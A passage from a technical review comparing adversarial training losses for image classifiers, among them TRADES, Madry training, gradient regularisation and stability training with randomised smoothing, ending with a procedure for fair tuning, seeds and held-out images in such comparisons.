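| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | ResNet-18 | 65.00% / 39.27% | 61.25% / 40.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ2 | ResNet-18 | 59.36% / 40.90% | 57.61% / 42.33% |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, Madry training is about half a point more robust than TRADES on the smaller network for both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On the larger network, TRADES is 0.4 points more robust on CIFAR-100. The two are equally robust on Tiny ImageNet, but TRADES has 3.4 points more natural accuracy, which makes it the better loss in that one setting. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, TRADES usually gives up natural accuracy for robustness.

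For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the ranking depends on the attack. TRADES leads Madry training by 0.6 points under 100-step PGD but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. TRADES also leads under 10-step PGD, so increasing the number of PGD steps to 100 does not reveal the reversal.

The pattern changes again under ℓ2 attacks, where TRADES is more robust than Madry training on CIFAR-100 (by 0.9 points) and Tiny ImageNet (by 1.4 points) but does worse on both measures on CIFAR-10. No simple rule based on the number of classes fits both sets of results. Choosing β separately for each dataset and attack might produce more consistent results.

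### Have revised KL losses replaced TRADES?

Several newer methods keep the structure of TRADES but change its penalty. Sournac and colleagues tested one of these, the 2024 Improved KL loss, which adds a temperature and separate weights for its parts. With basic augmentation, it reached 85.04% natural accuracy and 56.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, the latter 3.3 points higher than TRADES.

Most of that gain probably comes from the rest of the recipe. The Improved KL network also had adversarial weight perturbation, twice the initial learning rate and a smoother learning-rate schedule. TRADES with weight perturbation is a closer match:

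| Augmentation | TRADES with weight perturbation | Improved KL with weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.89% / 55.85% | 85.04% / 56.18% |
| Cutout | 85.40% / 56.39% | 82.67% / 55.85% |
| AugMix | 84.64% / 52.37% | 82.85% / 55.38% |

The 0.3-point lead with basic augmentation is within the variation between seeds. With Cutout, TRADES is better on both measures. The Improved KL loss has a clear advantage only with AugMix, where its AutoAttack accuracy varied by 0.10 points between seeds, compared with 2.98 for TRADES. Its main benefit in these runs may be more consistent results between seeds.

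Sournac and colleagues also ran a cleaner test by swapping the penalty inside their own method. Their network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities, so that the output also indicates how much evidence the network has. The penalty compares the logarithms of these parameters for the natural and attacked images. These logarithms are much like logits, because applying the softmax to them gives the predicted probabilities.

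With AugMix on WRN-34-10, the average of natural and AutoAttack accuracy was 69.81% with an ℓ2 penalty, 70.61% with the ordinary KL divergence and 71.51% with the Improved KL loss. This somewhat supports Zhang and colleagues' preference for a divergence over the squared distance in logit pairing. However, the three penalties have different scales, so the ranking also depends on how each is weighted. A network with a Dirichlet output also may not behave like an ordinary classifier.

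Changing the inner attack in the same method had much less effect. The average was 71.26% with a cross-entropy attack, 71.52% with a KL attack and 71.51% with an attack on the Improved KL loss. As in Gowal and colleagues' grid, the loss used for the weight update mattered more than the choice between cross-entropy and KL attacks.

The complete method reached 88.16% natural accuracy and 55.38% under AutoAttack with basic augmentation. Compared with TRADES plus weight perturbation, it gained 3.3 points on natural images and lost 0.5 under attack. The natural-image loss term contributes to this result. When training used AugMix, replacing that term with ordinary cross-entropy lowered the average of the two accuracies by 2.0 points, more than replacing the Improved KL penalty with ordinary KL. Researchers who vary only the robustness penalty in TRADES could therefore miss a larger gain from changing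 the natural-image term.

### Larger networks, synthetic images and ImageNet

Gowal and colleagues built their best models on TRADES. Their WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights as WRN-28-10, reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.88% with extra images. Neither result has a Madry counterpart with the same averaging, activation function and schedule, so they don't show whether TRADES beats Madry training at that size. The largest network with a matched pair is Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-20, where TRADES leads by about one point.

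Later researchers have enlarged CIFAR-10 with synthetic images, but none of these comparisons switches only the loss, between Madry training and TRADES, on a network trained that way. The closest evidence is Gowal and colleagues' test with 500,000 real images. Synthetic images could change the result because a larger training set reduces robust overfitting, and the two losses may not benefit equally.

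On ImageNet, *Generalist++* reports 64.02% natural accuracy and 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack for Madry training on ResNet-50, at a radius of 4/255. It includes no TRADES network for comparison. Wu and colleagues report that TRADES was unstable with 1,000 classes, so its lead on CIFAR-10 may not carry over.

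## Do gradient regularisation and stability training do better on other networks and tests?

With a strong enough penalty, gradient regularisation does much better than its 2019 score of 0%, and on networks with smooth activation functions it comes within a few points of adversarial training. Stability training alone still gives no protection against attacks. It becomes useful, mainly against small ℓ2 changes, when the classifier also adds noise to each image at test time.

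### A stronger penalty on CIFAR-10

Finlay and Oberman, who published in the same year as the TRADES experiment, trained a ResNeXt-34 (a relative of ResNet) with a penalty on the squared ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, at strengths λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. For comparison, they ran seven-step Madry training at radii of 2/255 and 8/255.

They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and three other attacks, and kept the most damaging result for each image. One of the four, the Boundary attack, uses no gradients. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but other attacks did better on a significant minority.

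| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Gradient regularisation, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Gradient regularisation, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| Madry training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Madry training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

Increasing λ from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 11.7 points and lowered natural accuracy by 2.6 points. This supports the suspicion that the 2019 penalty was too weak.

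Finlay and Oberman describe Madry-trained networks as about 5% more robust than their own best networks. That matches the gap at 8/255 between the λ = 1 network and the Madry network trained at 2/255. The gap to the Madry network trained at 8/255 is 12.7 points.

The Madry network trained at 2/255 beat the λ = 1 network on all three measures, though with 1,000 images its 1.7-point lead at 2/255 could be chance. Its main drawback was that it took 10.8 hours to train, against 5.2 for the λ = 1 network.

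They also tested the networks against ℓ2 attacks, using a squared ℓ2 penalty for the gradient-regularised ones. The gradient-regularised network with λ = 1 had an average distance to the nearest adversarial example of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for Madry training at 8/255 and 0.12 for no defence. This comparison favours gradient regularisation, because the Madry network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The gradient-regularised network's natural accuracy was also four points lower.

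A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1 had a robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 47.2% at 2/255 but only 4.1% at 8/255, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. An undefended network scored 9.8% and 1.1%. The ImageNet experiment did not include a Madry network.

### Bounds that the attacks broke

Finlay and Oberman used their sufficient condition for robustness to estimate how many images no attack could break.

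Finlay and Oberman estimated that at least 44.7% of images were robust for the λ = 1 network at 8/255, but accuracy under their own attacks was only 41.3%. For the λ = 0.1 network at 2/255, they estimated at least 80.6% and measured 75.1%. A true lower bound cannot exceed the accuracy under an attack on the same images, so these estimates are not certificates. Finlay and Oberman call their bounds heuristic and acknowledge that the bounds fail on some images.

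### Gradient regularisation, Madry training and TRADES on one network

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-40-10, a slightly deeper version of the network in the 2019 experiment, with each of the three methods. Hongyang Zhang, first author of the TRADES paper, was a co-author. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, with batches of 64 and an initial learning rate of 0.01. For gradient regularisation, they used Finlay and Oberman's code.

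They also tested local linearity regularisation, from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). It searches the allowed set for the point where the loss differs most from its linear estimate, then penalises that difference. Its inner search therefore looks for curvature instead of the highest loss.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) | Robust accuracy on training images |
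|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 25.26% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 26.55% |
| Madry training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 93.45% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 88.26% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 91.23% |

Gradient regularisation was clearly better than no defence, but it was half as robust as Madry training and less accurate on natural images. Judging by the last column, the two methods seem to fall short for different reasons. Madry training made the network robust on nearly all its training images, but most of this robustness did not carry over to new images. Gradient regularisation left three quarters of the training images open to attack, so better generalisation would have helped it little.

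Yang and colleagues also measured how fast each network's output can change within the allowed set. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 28.5 for gradient regularisation, 26.2 for Madry training and 425.7 for no defence. The gradient-regularised network was almost as smooth as the Madry one but only half as robust. Finlay and Oberman's condition could explain this, since a smooth network can still fail if its predictions on natural inputs lie close to the decision boundary.

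The ranking was the same on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine. At a small radius of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), gradient regularisation reached 62.14%, Madry training 82.25% and an undefended network 7.89%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the gap was 4.3 points on a larger network and 6.2 on a smaller one.

Yang and colleagues trained each network once, without weight decay, and did not aim for the best performance from any method. Their Madry network was badly overfitted, with a large gap between its results on training and test images. Pang and colleagues' recipe gave 56.60% accuracy under PGD-10 on a similar network. Gradient regularisation may also have done worse because its penalty used the ℓ2 norm while the attack used ℓ∞. The local linearity result, from Yang and colleagues' own implementation, conflicts with the original paper, which reports performance comparable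 to adversarial training.

### A transformer on ImageNet

The best results for gradient regularisation come from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. Their loss was

0.8 · (−log p(y)) + 1.2 · ε · ‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and g taken with respect to pixel values between 0 and 1. This is the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss with extra weight on the gradient term. Relative to the cross-entropy, the gradient counts 1.5 times as much as in that estimate.

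The gradient-regularised network started from a checkpoint already trained on ImageNet and trained for another 100 epochs, with the penalty computed by double backpropagation. The comparison network started from the same kind of checkpoint and used adversarial training with three PGD steps at 4/255.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
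|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient regularisation | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, gradient regularisation reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly higher natural accuracy. Each batch took 1.85 seconds, 63% of the 2.94 seconds that adversarial training took. A larger penalty narrowed the gap in robust accuracy to 3.6 points but reduced natural accuracy by about 1.5 points.

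A method that shrinks gradients needs careful checks for gradient masking, and this one passed several. The AutoAttack scores include Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. The gradient-regularised network kept 63.59% accuracy on images made by attacking the adversarially trained network, compared with about 54% when attacked directly. With masked gradients, the transferred images would often do more damage than the direct attack. Robust accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the attack radius grew.

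### Why ReLU networks do worse

Earlier work had mostly used ReLU networks, whereas Swin Transformers use GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. To test whether this mattered, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, another smooth function. After brief retraining, they trained each version for 50 epochs with both methods.

| Activation | Gradient regularisation (natural / AutoAttack) | Adversarial training (natural / AutoAttack) |
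|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy for gradient regularisation but only one for adversarial training. With SiLU, gradient regularisation was 2.8 points less robust than adversarial training and 1.3 points more accurate on natural images. Comparing the two losses only on a ReLU network would have understated how robust gradient regularisation can be.

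The ReLU network's low natural accuracy shows that training itself failed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes in the gradient of a ReLU network. To lower the penalty, the optimiser needs to know how a change in the weights will change the input gradient. Consider a single unit with output

v · ReLU(w·x + b)

The slope of a ReLU unit v·max(0, w·x + b) with respect to x is v·w when w·x + b is positive and zero when it is negative. A small change in b that keeps the sign of w·x + b leaves the slope the same, so the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero. If the change moves w·x + b across zero, the slope jumps by v·w. The derivative does not reflect this jump, so an update meant to shrink the gradient can switch on units that enlarge it.

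SiLU multiplies its input by a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it has no such jump. When w·x + b is zero, the derivative of the slope with respect to b is 0.5·v·w. The optimiser can therefore account for how the update will change the slope.

Gradient regularisation can work with ReLU, since Finlay and Oberman's ReLU network reached 41.3% on CIFAR-10. Their use of finite differences may have helped. The loss is continuous, so a penalty computed from its values at two points can respond when a unit switches on between them. These experiments did not compare finite differences with double backpropagation on the same ReLU network, so this explanation remains a guess.

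ReLU also probably does not explain the 0% score in 2019, because the failed ResNet-50 lost most of its natural accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues' network did not.

The choice of optimiser matters too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that gradient regularisation needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a learning-rate warm-up starting at 0.00001. Without these, performance collapsed at the penalty strengths needed to rival adversarial training, even on smooth networks. But Pang and colleagues found that Adam made Madry training less robust. Giving both methods the same optimiser and learning rate could therefore favour either one.

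### What the penalty still misses

The gap between the two Swin networks grows quickly with the radius, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The last doubling of the radius nearly quadruples the gap, which is roughly how the error of a linear estimate would grow. However, the adversarial training used a radius of 4/255 throughout, and training at a smaller radius might have widened the gap at that radius.

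Measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues along the path from the natural image to the attacked image support this explanation. At the natural image, the two networks had the same average gradient length, 0.31, and almost the same curvature. Towards the attacked image, both quantities rose faster in the gradient-regularised network. The penalty had flattened the loss at the natural image, where it was applied during training, and had less effect further away.

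The evidence at 8/255 is weaker. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, gradient regularisation reached 77.74% natural accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for three-step adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 2.5 points lower and its natural accuracy 7.9 points higher, which looks like a good trade-off.

But the adversarially trained network performed far worse than a well-tuned one can. Pang and colleagues' Madry-trained ResNet-18 reached 82.52% natural accuracy and 48.51% under AutoAttack, beating the gradient-regularised network by 4.8 and 8.9 points. The ImageNet comparison is more convincing because its baseline used a leading training recipe.

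### Penalties added to a single-step attack

Several newer methods combine a penalty with a one-step attack. The attack reduces training time, and the penalty is meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting. These methods train on attacked images, so their scores do not measure the effect of a gradient penalty alone.

Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark reimplements more than twenty fast methods in one codebase. Every method trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the same schedule and no extra data, and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. Pan and Yao hold back some training images to choose each checkpoint, run three random seeds, and report training time and memory alongside accuracy.

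Three of the methods add a smoothness penalty. GradAlign penalises differences in direction between the loss gradients at neighbouring points. ELLE penalises departures from a locally linear loss. NuAT uses the nuclear norm, a matrix norm, to keep the network's outputs smooth around each image. Instead of a penalty, N-FGSM adds strong random noise before the attack step.

| Method | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 training time | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet AutoAttack |
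|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 min | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 min | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 min | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 min | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46% | 49 min | 21.21% | 18.81% |
| Madry training | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 min | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Madry training, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 min | 26.90% | 19.77% |

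Pan and Yao list Madry results with and without weight averaging. The result with averaging is the fairest baseline because they state that they applied averaging to every method. On CIFAR-10, NuAT came within 0.4 points of that baseline in less than half the time. NuAT would seem to lead by almost six points if it were compared with the Madry network without averaging.

GradAlign scored 0.2 points more than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, well within the variation between seeds, and took almost three times as long. On Tiny ImageNet, it took ten hours, two more than Madry training, and was less robust than N-FGSM. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, but starting an attack from random noise, as N-FGSM does, worked about as well as GradAlign's penalty.

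ELLE's average on CIFAR-10 includes a failed run. Its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three seeds, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. The same calculation puts the failed run's accuracy under 50-step PGD at about 37%. If so, PGD missed most of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found, which indicates gradient masking, whereas catastrophic overfitting normally shows up under PGD as well.

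Results on CIFAR-10 did not reliably carry over to the other datasets. NuAT was the best of the three penalty methods on CIFAR-10 but the worst on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where it did worse than even plain FGSM training. ELLE was the least stable method on CIFAR-10 but varied by only 0.21 points on Tiny ImageNet.

*SORA* adds tests on medical images, with each method fixed at its best published settings. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, N-FGSM had only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. ELLE remained robust but needed much more compute or memory than the simplest methods. A search found no settings for the existing methods that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

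### When random noise is the right test

Zheng and colleagues designed stability training to handle ordinary image distortions such as JPEG compression, but it can also help against deliberate attacks through randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this procedure. Suppose a share p of the noisy copies, greater than one half, receives the winning class. Then no change to the original image with an ℓ2 length below

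σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a share of 99% gives 0.58. In practice, the classifier estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

The guarantee depends only on how consistently the network classifies noisy images, which stability training improves. This fits the finding that noise misses errors that an attack finds, because the noise has to be many times longer than the attack it protects against. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14 but certifies a radius below 1.

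*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* combines stability training with noise at test time, using an earlier and looser guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the combination had 80.5% natural accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. The best competing certified method in the comparison, which used several networks in sequence, had 68.8% natural accuracy and 58.7% certified accuracy. Stability training also raised certified accuracy compared with the same procedure without it.

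In the experiments, a network with stability training but no noise at test time was vulnerable to attack. This agrees with the 0.15% that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2019. Stability training had prepared their network to classify images with added noise, but their test left out the noise.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) use TRADES for ℓ∞ robustness and stability training for certified ℓ2 robustness. They certify the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

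Adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised certified ℓ2 accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5 points over stability training on the labelled images alone. The result was 10 points above the previous best, which stability training without the extra images probably also beat. Training takes little compute, but testing takes a lot, because certifying one image requires thousands of predictions instead of one.

Adversarial training can still help a smoothed classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that it gives better certificates with no change to the certification method. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) reports that both adversarial training and stability training improve the guarantee.

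Certified ℓ2 results are also weak evidence of how a network would do on the usual ℓ∞ test. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to about 2.3/255. Covering every change of up to 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the network would then have to give the same answer on all but about two in a trillion noisy copies of an image.

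## How should a fair comparison be run?

A fair comparison trains every network the same way apart from the loss, and puts equal effort into tuning each loss. Experimenters usually match the training more carefully than the tuning.

### Fixed settings or best settings

Some experiments compare losses under one fixed training recipe, which suits someone who already has a recipe and wants to change only the loss. Others give each method the same amount of tuning and compare them at their own best settings, which suits someone choosing a method from scratch.

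Comparing methods at fixed settings can give a different answer from comparing them after tuning. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs at β = 3, TRADES was unstable with small batches but not with large ones, so it would look far worse at a fixed small batch size than at a tuned one. Experimenters should therefore choose between these comparisons before training, because the choice determines which settings may differ between methods.

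### Three current practices

Using the same training recipe for every method can still favour some of them, because a change can help one loss more than another. Raising the weight decay, for example, helped Madry training more than TRADES. Pan and Yao use one recipe throughout and argue that adding weight averaging and label smoothing to every method gives none an advantage, but applying them uniformly does not guarantee this. Their benchmark shows how the methods rank under that recipe, and another recipe could produce a different ranking.

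NuAT, the single-step method with a nuclear-norm penalty, is an extreme case. Both Pan and Yao and *SORA* report its AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 over three seeds:

| Dataset | Pan and Yao | *SORA* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 18.60% ± 19.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.41% ± 3.29 | 22.19% ± 0.08 |

On CIFAR-100, NuAT scored lowest of 21 methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark but highest of the single-step methods in *SORA*. On datasets with many classes, the *SORA* experiments used a penalty weight of 1 instead of the usual 4, because training collapsed at 4. The lower weight may explain the better CIFAR-100 result, although the two groups' schedules also differed.

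A second practice is to use the same optimiser settings for every method but leave each older method's penalty weight at its published value. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) did this in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, which tests a new term that rewards a wide gap between the probability of the true class and those of the other classes. They trained every method with the same batch size, learning rate and weight decay, but tuned only their own term's weight on validation images.

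On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, the new term raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.92% to 53.57% for Madry training and from 53.07% to 54.21% for TRADES. Natural accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Madry training and rose by 0.7 for TRADES. The term probably helps, but tuning the baselines could have reduced the gain. In Pang and colleagues' experiments on the same architecture, label smoothing alone added 0.8 points to Madry training, about half of the 1.65-point gain here, without reducing natural accuracy.

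The shared settings can also favour the new method. Fakorede and colleagues trained the baselines with the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay as their own method. On CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, they used a weight decay of 0.0035, seven times their value for CIFAR-10. A published penalty weight may no longer be a good choice after such a change.

*SORA* goes further and retunes some of the baselines. It proposes a single-step method of the same name that adapts its attack step size during training. The baselines keep their published settings on familiar datasets, but on new ones the researchers started from those settings and adjusted them. They report spending at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning their own method.

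Giving each method equal time does not guarantee an equal search over settings, however. On PathMNIST, a tissue-image dataset, the published sweeps cover 27 combinations for SORA, seven for N-FGSM and five for GradAlign. SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 ranged from 19.90% to 46.85% across its 27 combinations, so the size of the search mattered.

Retuning also changes how far SORA leads ELLE, the method that penalises departures from a locally linear loss:

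| Method on PathMNIST | Natural accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ELLE, penalty weight 1,000 | 79.80% | 40.52% |
| ELLE, penalty weight 4,000 | 83.52% | 43.08% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 43.56% |

The main comparison uses the weight of 1,000. Raising it to 4,000 cuts SORA's lead under PGD-10 from 3.0 points to 0.5. The lower weight is reasonable for testing how well one group of settings works across many datasets, which is what *SORA* mainly investigates, but it is less suitable for deciding which method can do best on PathMNIST.

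TRADES did even worse with its weight fixed at β = 6. It scored exactly 18.64% on PathMNIST with both ResNet-18 and SENet-18, on natural images and under every attack. A network that always predicts the most common class would get the same score, and predicting one class for every image is one way to keep the TRADES penalty low. With PreActResNet-18, TRADES reached 48.28% under AutoAttack, so the failures on the other two networks do not show that the loss is unsuitable for PathMNIST. A search over β and the learning rate might have prevented them.

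### A procedure for comparing tuned methods

An experiment that compares each method at its best could run as follows:

1. Fix the architecture, training data, augmentation, learning-rate schedule and weight averaging for every method.
2. List the settings to search for each method, choose a range for each, and allow every method the same number of trial runs.
3. Choose the settings and the checkpoint on held-out training images.
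4. Retrain each chosen configuration with at least five new random seeds.
5. Attack the final networks with AutoAttack and check them for gradient masking.
6. Report natural accuracy, robust accuracy and compute together, and include the compute used for tuning.

Keeping the training recipe the same sometimes means removing parts of a published method. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two losses meant to push the decision boundary away from the training images. The more complex one, DyART, originally used weight averaging and 10 million synthetic images. Brooks and colleagues leave out both, then add other parts of DyART to the simpler method one at a time. This makes it easier to trace a gain to a particular component.

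It is fair to apply weight averaging to every method or to none, but the two choices may rank the methods differently. If the leading methods have close results, they are worth running both ways.

### What to search, and how much

Each method needs a search over its own settings and over any shared settings that affect it strongly. Earlier experiments suggest these:

| Method | Its own settings | Other settings to include |
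|---|---|---|
| Madry training | radius of the inner attack | weight decay, label smoothing |
| TRADES | β | weight decay, batch size, learning rate |
| Adversarial logit pairing | γ, share of natural images | targeted or untargeted inner attack |
| Gradient regularisation | λ, choice of norm | optimiser, learning-rate warm-up |
| Stability training | α, σ | learning rate |

Madry training should still be tuned, even though it has no penalty weight. Its trial runs can vary the attack radius and the other settings that affect the method.

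The activation function is harder to handle because it is part of the architecture. Gradient regularisation did badly on a ReLU version of ResNet-50 and well on smooth versions. The best solution is to repeat the whole comparison on a network with smooth activations, instead of testing only one method on it.

The range of a search matters as well as the number of runs. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the experimenter should extend the range. Zhang and colleagues tested ten values of β, and robust accuracy was still rising at the largest, 5.

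Trying more settings for one method than for another can give it a lead even when the settings make no difference. Suppose robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. The best of five runs will then average 0.28 points above the true mean, and the best of 27 will average 0.48 points above. Reporting the best run for each method would therefore give the more heavily searched one an extra 0.2 points by luck. Retraining the chosen configurations with new seeds removes this advantage.

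Methods given the same number of runs can still use different amounts of compute. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, four runs of N-FGSM took longer than one run of Madry training. A fast method that needs several attempts to work loses much of its speed advantage.

### How many images to hold out

Choosing settings on the test images would inflate the scores, so the search needs separate images. Pan and Yao hold out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, while Brooks and colleagues hold out 5,000.

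Choosing with 5,000 images is much more reliable than choosing with 1,000. Suppose two networks have the same true accuracy, but on 10% of attacked images one is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the measured gap is √(0.1/n) for n images, or 1.0 points with 1,000 images and 0.45 with 5,000. A set of 1,000 can detect a large fall from robust overfitting, but it cannot reliably separate two values of β whose accuracies differ by half a point.

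Holding out 5,000 images removes a tenth of the training data. One compromise is to hold out all 5,000 during the search, then return 4,000 to the training set for the final runs and use the remaining 1,000 to choose the checkpoint.

### Comparing methods at equal natural accuracy

A search also needs a rule for what counts as best. Picking the highest robust accuracy would favour a large β in TRADES, whatever it did to natural accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' results on ResNet-18 show how the exchange between the two changes. The last column gives the robust accuracy gained for each point of natural accuracy lost since the row above:

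| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | – |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 1.98 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.04 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.33 |

Suppose a hypothetical rival method has 85.0% natural accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy on the same network. It is 3.6 points less robust than TRADES at β = 5, but 2.3 points more robust than TRADES at β = 1. A paper could report either result as a comparison of the two methods, but both mostly reflect the choice of β.

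It is better to compare them at the same natural accuracy. The rival's 85.0% lies between the TRADES results for β = 2 and β = 3, and the fraction of the way from one to the other is

(85.22 − 85.0) / (85.22 − 83.82) = 0.157

Moving the same fraction of the way between the robust accuracies gives

48.22 + 0.157 × (49.67 − 48.22) = 48.45

TRADES leads by about 1.4 points of robust accuracy when natural accuracy is equal, so more than half of its 3.6-point lead came from accepting lower natural accuracy. By the same method, at the rival's robust accuracy of 47.0%, TRADES would have about 85.8% natural accuracy, a lead of 0.8 points.

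The straight-line estimate is reasonable here because the two results are close together. The trade-off gets steadily worse as β rises, which suggests the real curve lies slightly above the line. Extending the line beyond the tested values would be much less reliable.

Averaging natural and robust accuracy is simpler, but it weights the two equally. On these results, the average is highest at β = 3, narrowly ahead of β = 2. Someone who cares more about robustness to attacks would choose a larger β, so a full report should give the whole curve of natural against robust accuracy. It should also give a curve for the rival method, since other settings may balance the two better than its single result at 85.0%.

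### How many seeds are enough?

If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of s between seeds, and each method has n runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

s × √(2/n)

If the standard deviation between seeds, s, is 0.24 points, close to the 0.23 that Gowal and colleagues measured for Madry training, the standard error of the difference between two methods' means is 0.24 points with two seeds per method and 0.15 with five. The table also gives the smallest gap that would pass the usual 5% significance test. That gap is larger when the experimenter has to estimate s from the same few runs.

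| Seeds per method | Standard error | Gap needed, spread known | Gap needed, spread estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Two seeds would be enough to confirm a nine-point lead like the one reported for TRADES in 2019. The lead of about one point in later matched tests is borderline with two seeds if the spread between seeds is unknown, but clear with five. Pang and colleagues' 0.3-point lead for TRADES on ResNet-18 would be borderline even with five. A true gap equal to the significance threshold would fail the test about half the time, so a non-significant result does not prove that two methods are equal.

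*SORA* compares ten-step Madry training with TRADES on four CIFAR-10 networks, using three seeds for each. The differences in AutoAttack accuracy (TRADES minus Madry) were 0.35, −0.04, 0.60 and 0.12 points. The largest difference, on WRN-28, is less than two standard errors, since the Madry runs there had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. None of the four comparisons reliably separates the methods.

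The difference is clearer in Fakorede and colleagues' baselines, where TRADES beat Madry training by 1.0 points on ResNet-18 and 1.15 points on WRN-34-10. These results also used three seeds, and the standard deviations were all between 0.09 and 0.13.

Training with more seeds does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test images. If two networks disagree on 10% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a different sample of images would typically change the accuracy gap by about 0.3 points. A one-point lead is still convincing, but a 0.3-point lead may apply only to this test set.

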